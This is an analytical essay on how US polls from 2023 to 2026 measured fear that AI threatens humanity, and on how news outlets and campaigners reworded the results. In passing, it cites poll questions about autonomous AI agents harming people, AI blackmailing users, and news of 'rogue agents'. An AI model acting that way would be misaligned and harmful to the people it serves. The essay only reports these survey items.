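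Many people also find probabilities hard to use. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes British research from the 1960s in which interviewers asked people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes. Very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only 1 of 246 knew how to work it out. Someone who answers "1 in 2" about extinction may therefore mean only that it might or might not happen.

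When Public First asked people who put the risk from AI below 1% for their reasons, 53% answered that something else, such as nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilization. These respondents seem to have been comparing dangers instead of estimating a probability, since the risk from AI could be above 1% and still be lower than the risk from nuclear war.

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), Public First's own report, gives the share who put the risk at 10% or more as 19% in one place and 26% in another. The tables support 26%, and the 19% appears to leave out one of the answer groups that held 7% of respondents. The report also describes the 26% as a share of those who expressed an opinion, but it is a share of all respondents. Among those who gave an estimate, the share was 37% (26/71).

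### How far the pollsters' defence holds

Pollsters know about these problems. Langer Research, which has long conducted polls for ABC News, sums up the dangers of questionnaire design as "you get what you ask". The argument for still using simple questions is that people can answer them quickly, pollsters can repeat them cheaply, and the answers show which way the public leans.

Repeating a question with the same wording can measure change in opinion even when the wording biases each result. In the experiment on women in politics, agreement that men were better suited to it fell by 9 points between 1974 and 1982 in both versions of the question. The agree-disagree version exaggerated support for that view by about the same amount in both years, so it still measured the change correctly. Schuman and Scott found that results from both versions of the courts question also changed in parallel,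 though they warned that this won't hold for every kind of wording effect. Media pollsters have seldom repeated questions to track views on whether AI threatens humanity.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable. In 1982, the gap between the least and most educated was 30 points with the agree-disagree version, more than double the 13 points with the forced choice.

Simple questions show which side leads when one is far ahead. The Reuters/Ipsos result leans towards alarm even after the hypothetical 14-point correction. When opinion is more evenly divided, the answer options can decide which side appears to lead. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities had offered more levels of good and harm, and 19%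 of its respondents were in the middle, compared with 46% of Monmouth's. Monmouth's definition of AI may also have frightened people. The samples and dates differed too, but Americans can't have changed their minds that much in three months.

Kalton and Schuman explain that an experiment can show that the wording of an opinion question matters but usually can't identify the best wording, because answers about opinions, unlike answers about facts, can't be checked against records. That is a good reason to trust a conclusion only if it holds across several reasonable ways of asking.

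The main polls' headline figures run from 46% to 76%. Eight of the polls offered a graded scale and published the strongest answer separately. In seven of those, between 17% and 25% of respondents chose it, while in the eighth, Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 38% did. Most of the variation in the headline figures therefore comes from people with milder views, who are counted differently depending on the question. The strongest answers aren't equivalent, since "very worried" is a lower bar than "almost certain", and careless respondents may account for some of them. Still, a committed minority of about a fifth is a more stable finding than any of the majorities.

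| Poll | Form of question | "Don't know" option (share with no opinion) | Headline figure | Strongest answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Concern scale | Only if volunteered (under 1%) | 55% | 25% |
| Public First, March 2023 | Concern scale, any danger from AI | Yes (8%) | 56% | 22% |
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Concern scale | Yes (14%) | 46% | 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Agree-disagree | Yes (17%) | 61% | Not available |
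| Quinnipiac, May 2023 | Forced choice | Only if volunteered (15%) | 54% | No grades |
| Harris, July 2023 | Forced choice | No | 74% | No grades |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2023 | Concern scale, three alarmed answers to one | Yes (6%) | 76% | 24% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Agree-disagree | Yes (20%) | 58% | 24% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood scale | No | 53% | 20% |
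| Politico, September 2026 | Graded estimate of risk | Yes (15%) | 63% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern scale | Only if volunteered (2%) | 73% | 38% |

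## Which dangers do people have in mind, and how much do they matter to them?

People who tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity may be picturing a machine that turns on its makers, or a criminal who makes a virus with a chatbot's help. Their answer doesn't show which danger they mean or whether they ever think about it when nobody is asking. Several polls, most of them from 2026, asked about the kind of danger or about its importance. One asked the same voters about both extinction and their top issues.

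### People using AI, or AI acting alone

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

Most of the 73% who were concerned about human survival didn't name agents as the greater worry, even though the result came at the end of a month full of news about rogue agents. At least 40% of all respondents (73 − 33) were concerned about survival but didn't choose agents.

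These people may still have been thinking of extinction, because a virus that someone designed with AI could kill as many people as a rogue agent. But "harm to humanity" also covers fraud, faked videos and mass surveillance, which are far more familiar. The question also doesn't separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be. A respondent could choose human misuse because it happens every day and still think a runaway AI would be much worse.

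The 33% also understates how many people worry about agents at all, because respondents could choose only one answer. In the September CBS News poll, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing the models, so some people must have had both worries.

It is also unclear which humans respondents had in mind. Terrorists and hostile governments are the usual examples, but many Americans are suspicious of the companies that make AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage people to use AI for. Of those asked, 78% thought they wanted it to replace human workers, and the same share thought they wanted it to give themselves more power. Someone who sees the industry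 this way could easily agree that AI threatens humanity, meaning that a few rich people threaten everyone else.

An advocacy poll from a year earlier combined the two kinds of danger in a single question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and gave as examples developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. A person would presumably be behind the weapons, but the blackmailer could be a criminal or the AI itself. Of those polled, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

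Vivid examples like these make it easier to say yes. Yet the share who did was the same as the share in Politico's September 2026 poll who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, a far greater danger than blackmail. The size of an alarmed majority is therefore a poor guide to which danger people have in mind.

### Worries in people's own words

All of these questions named the danger. An open-ended question leaves respondents to raise any danger themselves, in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories afterwards. When Fox News asked registered voters an open-ended question about AI in May 2023, 16% of the answers fell into the category "afraid, scared, dangerous".

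In the same month, 61% agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement about the future of humankind. The two results are compatible, because no single kind of answer to an open-ended question is likely to get a large share. But the 16% gives some idea of how many people think of fear first, and it includes every kind of fear, from losing savings to the destruction of the planet.

Two years later, the polling firm Civiqs asked people why they distrusted AI. Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) covers more than 10,000 Americans polled between April and August 2025. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it maliciously, and that it is not controlled and regulated enough.

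The first of these is a complaint about chatbots that already exist. The last might include fear of AI escaping human control, but it could at least as easily reflect a wish for stricter laws. People who gave these reasons could also believe that AI might end humanity, since people answering a question about safety don't list everything they believe. Still, extinction was not among the main reasons that came to mind when they thought about why AI is unsafe.

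When a pollster mentions control over AI, most people say it is important. From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

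Respondents rated some other goals lower. Only about half gave such a high rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, got a similar result on control that summer. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

But these are ratings, and respondents never had to put one issue above another.

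### Expecting extinction, ranking AI low

In The Argument's poll, which ended on 3 June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. When voters had to choose their two top issues, only 6% named AI, according to Jain, the magazine's director of political data, in a live video about the results. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

These three figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table.

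| Share of all voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who expected extinction, the share who ranked AI highly was

2/27 = 7%

and among everyone else it was

4/73 = 5%

So voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue.

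The 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. At one extreme, 4% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with 7% of the rest. At the other, the figures were 11% and 3%. Sampling error adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the gap between the groups, even before allowing for weighting. The poll therefore can't show whether people who expected extinction were somewhat more likely to rank AI highly. But even if the figure was 11%, nearly nine in ten of them thought that two other issues mattered more.

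Some of the 2% may have named AI because of jobs or electricity bills, so the figure also doesn't measure how many people put extinction near the top of their concerns.

The magazine titled the video "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care". "Don't care" goes further than the result, because this group includes voters who ranked AI third as well as those who ranked it last. "Could" is also too weak, because these voters thought extinction was likely.

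A poll taken the following week suggests that few voters name AI as their top issue. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters, from 8 to 11 June, to say in a few words what the most important political issue was. The economy came first with 32%, followed by politics with 12% and Iran with 10%. AI had no category of its own, so any answers that mentioned it were counted in other categories. Miscellaneous answers made up 6%.

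Only 1% named climate change, although it had a category and 62% of adults had blamed it for more frequent heatwaves in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Evidently, a low ranking doesn't mean that Americans doubt a danger. Many believe in a large, slow one but still name the economy when they can give only one answer.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Despite AI's low rankings, most respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted American AI companies to slow down or pause. Given four options for what the companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

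CBS News likewise summarized its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's poll from the same month found more support for a halt. Landymore reports that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Donald Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

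Advocates have reported even higher percentages. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against developing uncontrolled AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and to ban "superintelligent" AI altogether. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and Common Dreams reported that over two-thirds agreed with it.

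| Poll | What respondents judged | For stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options on pace, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether to pause, or keep building for the benefits | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI until there are rules, and to ban superintelligence | Over two-thirds |

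Much of this spread probably comes from the answers each poll offered. In the Quinnipiac poll, people who wanted companies to be more careful could choose "slow down". Without that option, some of them will accept a pause as the closest answer to what they want. A pause also sounds more reasonable when the question describes the conditions for ending it. On this evidence, about three in ten Americans prefer a halt to a slowdown, and roughly twice as many will accept a halt if a pollster presents it as a temporary safety measure.

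The wish for a slower pace is more consistent. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same overall share, 63%, in February, long before the September warnings.

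The two results are less alike than they look, because 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone in its poll can have been recorded as unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (63/84), compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll (64/99). Opinion may have softened between the two polls. More probably, people without a firm view chose "about right" when they had no way to say they were unsure. In either case, September's warnings don't seem to have made many more people believe that AI is moving too fast.

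Many people who do not fear for humanity also support caution. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of respondents supported the standards without having that concern. They may have wanted accurate answers or protection from fraud.

Conversely, at least 15% of respondents in Politico's poll (63 − 48) saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't want a pause. Some of them may prefer regulation or think that a pause would only help China. Others may not have taken their answer about the risk very seriously.

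### Is the fear shallow?

The simplest explanation of the low rankings is that most of the fear is shallow. A respondent faces no consequences for saying that AI will probably end humanity, and many people who say it may never have thought about it before. If they expected AI to kill their children, they would probably not rank two other issues above it.

Their daily behaviour is at least compatible with this. Rutgers found in August 2026 that half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of the people who used it every day. But giving up a chatbot would barely reduce the risk of extinction, so even a badly frightened person would have little reason to stop, much as people who worry about the climate often still drive to work.

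The answers to the policy questions are weak evidence that people's concern is more than shallow, because respondents also give up nothing by answering them. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did include a drawback, slower development, but many respondents would see that as a drawback for the companies, or not as a drawback at all.

The alternative explanation is that people hear a question about top issues as one about politics, so they name problems that politicians are fighting over and that affect their own lives. A danger can be real and enormous but have little bearing on how they vote.

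In 2026, neither party had much to offer voters who were worried about AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said they could trust neither. When Fox News asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving only 3% who didn't choose. Voters pick a party when they have to, but many apparently have no confidence in the one they pick.

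They don't expect much from the government either. In the CBS News survey of May 2026, 47% thought the federal government probably would not make sure that people use AI appropriately, and another 20% thought it certainly would not. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it.

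People also seem to think AI does more damage to other people's lives than to their own. In its April 2026 poll, Fox News asked 1,001 voters whether AI helps, hurts or makes no difference in several areas.

| Area | Hurts | Helps | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| Job creation in the US | 56% | 21% | 21% |
| The national economy | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 28% |
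| Their own personal life | 30% | 26% | 43% |

Nearly twice as many voters said AI hurt job creation as said it hurt them personally, and voters most often said it made no difference to their own lives. A month earlier, a Quinnipiac University poll had found that 47% of adults thought AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all.

People react more strongly when AI affects their own community. In the same Quinnipiac poll, adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of those opposed, 72% gave electricity costs as one of their reasons and 64% gave water use. Fortune reported that by October, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. Extinction had no comparable prominence in those campaigns.

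The Argument's poll found a similar pattern for jobs. According to Jain, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. People respond to how close the danger feels, which may differ from how close it is. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, and noted that research puts the actual share of job losses lower.

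Politics and distance explain well why so few Americans rank AI highly, but they explain less well why voters who expected extinction ranked it barely higher than everyone else did. Both groups faced the same two parties and had much the same experience of AI in daily life, but those who expected extinction had an additional, very strong reason to care. If they had taken that expectation seriously, many more than 7% of them should have named AI.

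The second explanation could still hold if people are fatalistic. Someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks nobody can prevent it has no reason to call it a political priority. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the Fortune story he also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which he said robots "came back and killed everybody". He said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

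Fatalism can't account for everyone, though. Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, which would be strange if they thought it made no difference. Some may believe that a slowdown would help but will never happen. Perhaps the voters in The Argument's poll expected extinction centuries from now, in which case putting inflation first is sensible.

A low ranking for AI doesn't by itself show that people are unafraid, because climate change ranks just as low. But voters who expect extinction rank AI almost the same as voters who don't, which suggests that most of the 27% don't act on that expectation. They may still hold it sincerely, just as someone can believe a major earthquake is likely in their city and never buy a torch.

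That could change quickly. Jain compared AI with abortion, saying that ending the constitutional right established in *Roe v. Wade* was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

The comparison is limited because opinions about AI are much newer than those about abortion. Americans had argued about abortion for half a century, and most knew which side they were on before the ruling made the issue urgent. An AI crisis might change what people think as well as how much they care. The Argument's poll also came before the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so its 6% figure may already be out of date.

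## How did headlines and advocates present the results?

Most people who saw the 61% figure read it in a news story. The stories that spread it paraphrased the statement respondents had judged, usually in stronger words. Campaigners have since used figures like it to argue for slowing AI down, while critics have argued that AI's more ordinary harms deserve the attention instead.

### From "may risk" to "existential threat"

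The topline that Ipsos (2023) published for the May poll shows the wording respondents saw. As in August 2025, the statement was that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful" that they "may risk the future of humankind". The 61% combines the 26% who agreed strongly and the 35% who agreed somewhat.

Ipsos itself first changed the poll's wording when it wrote in its summary, which AI Impacts quotes, that the effects could be so harmful that they "would" risk humankind's future. It kept the rest of the sentence, including the mention of uncontrollable effects.

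Reuters left out those effects and one of the two hedges. Its story opened by reporting that, according to most Americans surveyed, AI "could put the future of humanity at risk". It dropped the remaining hedge in the headline, where it reported that 61% of Americans "say" AI threatens humanity's future. Those respondents had only clicked "agree" under a longer and more tentative sentence.

Other outlets then retold the Reuters story. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023) described agreement with the poll's statement as a view, which suggests that people already held the opinion, although some may have formed it on the spot. Business Insider reported that 61% believed AI poses "an existential threat". By 2023 that phrase commonly meant extinction or something close to it, but someone worried about political chaos or mass unemployment could have agreed with Ipsos's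 statement.

TechSpot also got the number wrong, writing "over two-thirds (61%)". Reuters had reported in one sentence that more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI and that 61% believed it could threaten civilization, and TechSpot probably merged the two results.

| Version | Claim about AI | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos's questionnaire | Its uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that they may risk humankind's future | |
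| Ipsos's summary | Its uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that they would risk humankind's future | "May" became "would" |
| Reuters, opening sentence | It could put humanity's future at risk | The uncontrollable effects and one hedge disappeared |
| Reuters, headline | It threatens humanity's future | "Could" disappeared |
| The Hill | It is a threat to humanity's future | Agreeing with a statement became holding a view |
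| Business Insider | It poses an existential threat to humanity | An unspecified risk became an existential one |
| TechSpot | It is a threat to humanity's future | 61% became "over two-thirds" |

The last three outlets probably all worked from the Reuters story and not from one another. Each reported how Trump voters and evangelical Christians answered. Those figures are in the Reuters story but not in Ipsos's topline, which divides respondents only by party.

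Ars Technica was the most open about its source. It told readers that it had no access to the methodology or raw results at press time, and that "AI" means different things to different people. It still ran the 61% under a headline much like Reuters's. It also wrote that "negative scare messaging" seemed to be having an impact. A single poll can't show this because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

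Reuters reported that three times as many people foresaw "adverse outcomes" from AI as didn't. The actual ratio was 61 to 22, or about 2.8. Ars Technica took the result to mean that Americans' fears of harm far outweighed their optimism about AI's benefits. But someone who disagrees that AI may put humankind's future at risk isn't necessarily optimistic about it, and none of the poll's four statements about AI mentioned a benefit.

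"Threatens" is arguably a fair summary. In everyday English, a cracked dam threatens the village below even if it will probably hold. On that reading, the Reuters headline goes little further than what respondents agreed to. But in the same poll, only 52% agreed when Ipsos stated without a "could" or "may" that AI is bad for humanity. Nobody tested the headline's own claim, but a blunter statement about humanity's future might also have drawn fewer than 61%.

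Headlines sometimes made a result sound less certain. A week after the Reuters story, Quinnipiac released a poll that The Hill reported under a headline saying most people thought AI "could" threaten humanity. AI Impacts summarises the answer those people chose as "AI poses a danger to humanity". The Hill therefore removed "could" from one result and added it to another, which looks more like indifference to wording than a wish to alarm.

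### Errors about groups

Reuters reported that 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed with the statement, compared with 24% of other Christians, but it didn't give the figure for all respondents. Two outlets made reporting errors as a result.

NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds* called both percentages "remarkably low" compared with the overall population. It apparently compared the shares who agreed strongly to the 61% of the population who agreed at all. The right comparison is with the 26% of all respondents who agreed strongly, and evangelicals were 6 points above that, at 32%.

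Business Insider wrongly told readers that Christians were among the most concerned. Among Christians who weren't evangelical, 24% agreed strongly, slightly below the share of all respondents.

Reuters also chose to compare people by their 2020 vote, which gave a 10-point gap between Trump and Biden voters. By party, the gap was 8 points, with 67% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats agreeing. The party figures allow a like-for-like comparison with August 2025, when Democrats were more likely to agree than Republicans. Agreement had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen by 6 among Democrats.

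### Were crime and the economy bigger worries?

The May 2023 story also understated concern about AI. Reuters wrote that crime and the economy "rank higher", citing the 77% of respondents who supported more police funding and the 82% who were worried about a recession. TechSpot repeated both figures and called this good news for companies like OpenAI.

Each figure came from a different kind of question. Ipsos had asked how concerned people were about a recession if Congress failed to raise the debt ceiling and the government defaulted, not how concerned they were about a recession in general. The 77% figure is the share of people who said they would be more likely to support a presidential candidate who wanted more money for the police, which doesn't measure how much they worried about crime.

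The poll did allow a fair comparison, because Ipsos asked about the increased use of AI and four other worries with the same answer options.

| Worry | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 presidential election | 41% | 73% |
| The US defaulting on its debt | 34% | 69% |
| The increased use of AI | 33% | 68% |
| Respondents or their family being hurt or killed in a shooting | 34% | 66% |
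| More immigration after the end of Title 42, a pandemic border rule | 36% | 65% |

About as many people were concerned about AI as about a default or a shooting, so the table doesn't support the claim that AI ranked well below the economy and crime. It also doesn't show which of the five mattered most to people, because they could be concerned about all of them.

### The same statement in August 2025

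In August 2025, 58% of adults agreed with the statement on humankind's future, almost as many as in 2023. This time the Reuters story, by Lange and Alper, didn't mention that result. It opened with the 71% who were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. New India Abroad carried the story under the headline *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*.

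The largest share of respondents, 77%, were concerned about AI and political chaos, but Reuters put a different finding in its headline. Davis (2025) pointed out in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, that job losses came second. She described the respondents as "U.S. workers" who were "increasingly fearful", but Ipsos had interviewed adults in general. The question about job losses also seems to have been new, so it couldn't show an increase.

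Ipsos headlined its own release with support for government regulation. The release included the 67% who expected consequences that people can't control, but it also left out the 58%.

Reuters didn't explain its choice, but the news at the time may have influenced it. In May 2023, a Senate hearing and a series of public warnings had made AI's dangers a leading news story. By 2025, people were asking how AI would affect employment, even though, as Lange and Alper noted, there were few signs of mass unemployment. Editors also prefer fresh results, and a drop from 61% to 58% isn't very newsworthy. These are sensible reasons for picking one result over another, but they are unrelated to how many people feared for humanity.

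From 2023 to 2025, answers to the repeated question barely changed. Anyone who followed public opinion through headlines would have concluded that Americans stopped worrying about humanity's future some time after 2023 and started again in September 2026, so the number of stories about existential fear is a poor measure of how common that fear is.

In 2023, Reuters passed over another result from the same set of statements, in which 62% agreed that companies should pay a penalty when they replace workers with AI. That was one point more than agreed with the statement about humankind's future, and more people agreed strongly (32% compared with 26%). Reuters could have used the same data for a story about Americans wanting to fine companies that automate jobs.

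### September 2026: one poll, several headlines

Politico's September 2026 poll is a good test of headline writing because several outlets covered the same question within three days. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 63% called it at least moderate. That question did not cover how they felt about the risk.

Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, matched the results most closely. The version in The Express Tribune reported that a majority "see risk" that AI could destroy humanity. The first two paragraphs explained that this meant at least a moderate risk and gave the percentage who chose each of the three higher answers. Its one slip was rounding 63% up to "about two-thirds".

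Common Dreams, a progressive news site, kept "could" in its headline but said that people feared a risk rather than that they saw one. When the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked voters in July 2023 whether they felt afraid of AI, 55% agreed and 39% didn't, according to AI Impacts. The word "fear" therefore has some support, but from a different question with a smaller majority.

According to Landymore's headline for the technology site Futurism, most Americans were "now terrified". The poll supports neither word. Politico's figure was a single reading, so it can't show the change that "now" implies. The nearest measure of terror is how often people worry. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 8% worried about AI in their daily lives "a lot" or "nearly all the time". That share has probably grown since, but it would have to be more than six times as large to make a majority.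 Landymore's article was milder than its headline, and began with Americans "harboring some apocalyptic fears".

Sputnik reported in its headline that most Americans thought the risk was real. Its 78% total included the 15% of respondents who had called the risk small.

Politico also loosened its own wording. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a second Politico story, which described the 63% as people who saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. That story was mainly about competition with China. According to Sputnik, 43% of respondents found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would rather accept the risk to keep the lead. At least 20% of respondents (63 − 43) therefore saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity without finding it acceptable to fall behind,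 which readers of the first story alone would probably not have guessed.

### Headlines from the people who ran the poll

CBS News headlined its own September poll with the question "Will AI harm humans?", which no opinion poll can answer, followed by the policy finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The article began by saying that a powerful technology can do good or harm, then said that pessimism currently outweighs optimism. The headline could have used a more alarming finding, that most respondents worried AI models would harm people on their own. The network's survey staff wrote the article, which may explain the restraint.

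The headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's release led with its most dramatic number, the 73% who were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, followed by the 86% who supported independent safety standards. The wording was accurate, and the first paragraph separated the "very" from the "somewhat" concerned. But Brian O'Neill, the computer scientist whom the university quoted on the results, stressed instead that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

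O'Neill was right that more people chose human misuse as their greater concern. A headline about that result would have been just as accurate, but would have given a different impression of what Americans fear. It would also have been less striking, because people have long worried about how others might use new weapons.

The Associated Press story on its October poll ran under two headlines. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gave the main finding, and the full headline also named the pollster. Fortune's headline added that 8 in 10 "want it kept under human control". Respondents had rated how important it was for the government to ensure human control, and few people would call it unimportant.

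YouGov may have had the best headline of the autumn: liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity. It specifies whose opinion changed and in which direction. YouGov could support "increasingly" because it had asked the question repeatedly since 2023.

In these examples, the organisations that ran a poll mostly stayed closer to its wording than the outlets that retold it, probably because they had the questionnaire to refer to. Reuters in 2023 and The Argument, with its "don't care" title for Jain's video, were exceptions.

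### What campaigners did with the figures

In the first story on the poll, Reuters quoted an advocate, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter that had called for a six-month pause. Klein compared the moment to the start of the nuclear era and said that public perception was "consistent with the need to take action". The poll hadn't shown support for any particular action against AI's larger dangers. The only remedy among its four statements on AI was the penalty for replacing workers.

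Campaigners have since tended to commission their own polls. A media poll can show that people are uneasy, but to influence a legislator, campaigners need to show support for a specific rule. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute announced its launch in 2023 with a poll on AI's risks. In September 2025, Demand Progress asked about weapons and blackmail, then whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. People who have just thought about AI-made nuclear weapons are more likely to support that requirement.

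The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) followed in February on a campaign website, based on online interviews with 1,004 likely voters over two days. Some advocacy polls are careful about method, and this one reported a margin of error of 4.7 points. The simple formula gives 3.1 points for a sample of that size, which suggests that the pollster allowed for a design effect of about 2.3. The margins stated by Politico and Demand Progress included no such allowance.

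The most direct link to legislation came in September 2026, when Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI. Over two-thirds agreed with it. In the same month, Common Dreams reported Politico's 63% figure alongside a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, to "pump the brakes" until there are rules to prevent grave harm. The journalist made that connection, and it doesn't show that the poll influenced the senator. It is easier to document campaigners using polls on AI and humanity than to find a bill or hearing that depended on one.

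AI Impacts attaches warnings to several of the polls on its list. For example, it notes that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results.

Selective release can mislead even if every published poll is sound. Suppose that a group runs the same poll five times, with 1,000 people each time, and publishes only the best result. If true support is 50%, chance gives each poll a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest of five will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high:

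1.16 × 1.6 = 1.9

An error of about 2 points matters little, but a campaigner can change the figure much more by choosing which question wording to cite. In the autumn of 2026, support for a halt to AI development was 30% in one poll and over two-thirds in another, largely because the polls offered different options. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. An advocate who cites the 72% as support for the legally enforced pause overstates that support by more than 20 points.

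Campaigners can fairly reply to complaints about the wording that their argument doesn't require most Americans to expect extinction. People insure houses they never expect to burn down, and someone who sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything has good reason to want precautions. A few companies are taking this risk on behalf of everyone else, so the public has a claim to be consulted even if its estimates are vague. Support for caution also persists when the question changes substantially, whereas the level of fear varies. In Quinnipiac's poll, that support persisted even when the question mentioned that caution would slow development.

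This is a strong argument for quoting the results on policy, but a weaker one for quoting 61% or 73%, which don't show what people want anyone to do. Those figures also aren't evidence that AI is dangerous, because most respondents are guessing, with no special knowledge of the subject.

### What critics say

Ars Technica contrasted the poll with the views of three researchers, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote an influential critique of large language models. They agree that AI systems can do harm, but they think worrying about an AI apocalypse is misguided. They would rather focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

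Their argument is about AI policy rather than this poll, but it raises a fair question about what pollsters choose to ask. Headlines about a poll depend on its questions, so if pollsters ask about humankind's future and not about the people who label training data for low pay, no headline will report that Americans care about those workers. Respondents' priorities also give the critics some support. More people chose human misuse of AI than autonomous agents as their greater worry, and in May 2023 more people strongly agreed with penalising companies that replace workers than with the statement on humankind.

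Fear of catastrophe doesn't necessarily distract people from these other harms. In May 2023, 61% of respondents agreed that AI might put humankind at risk and 62% agreed that companies should pay for lost jobs, so at least 23% (61 + 62 − 100) must have agreed with both. The critics could still be right about news coverage and legislators' time, which may be scarcer than public concern, but these polls don't measure either.

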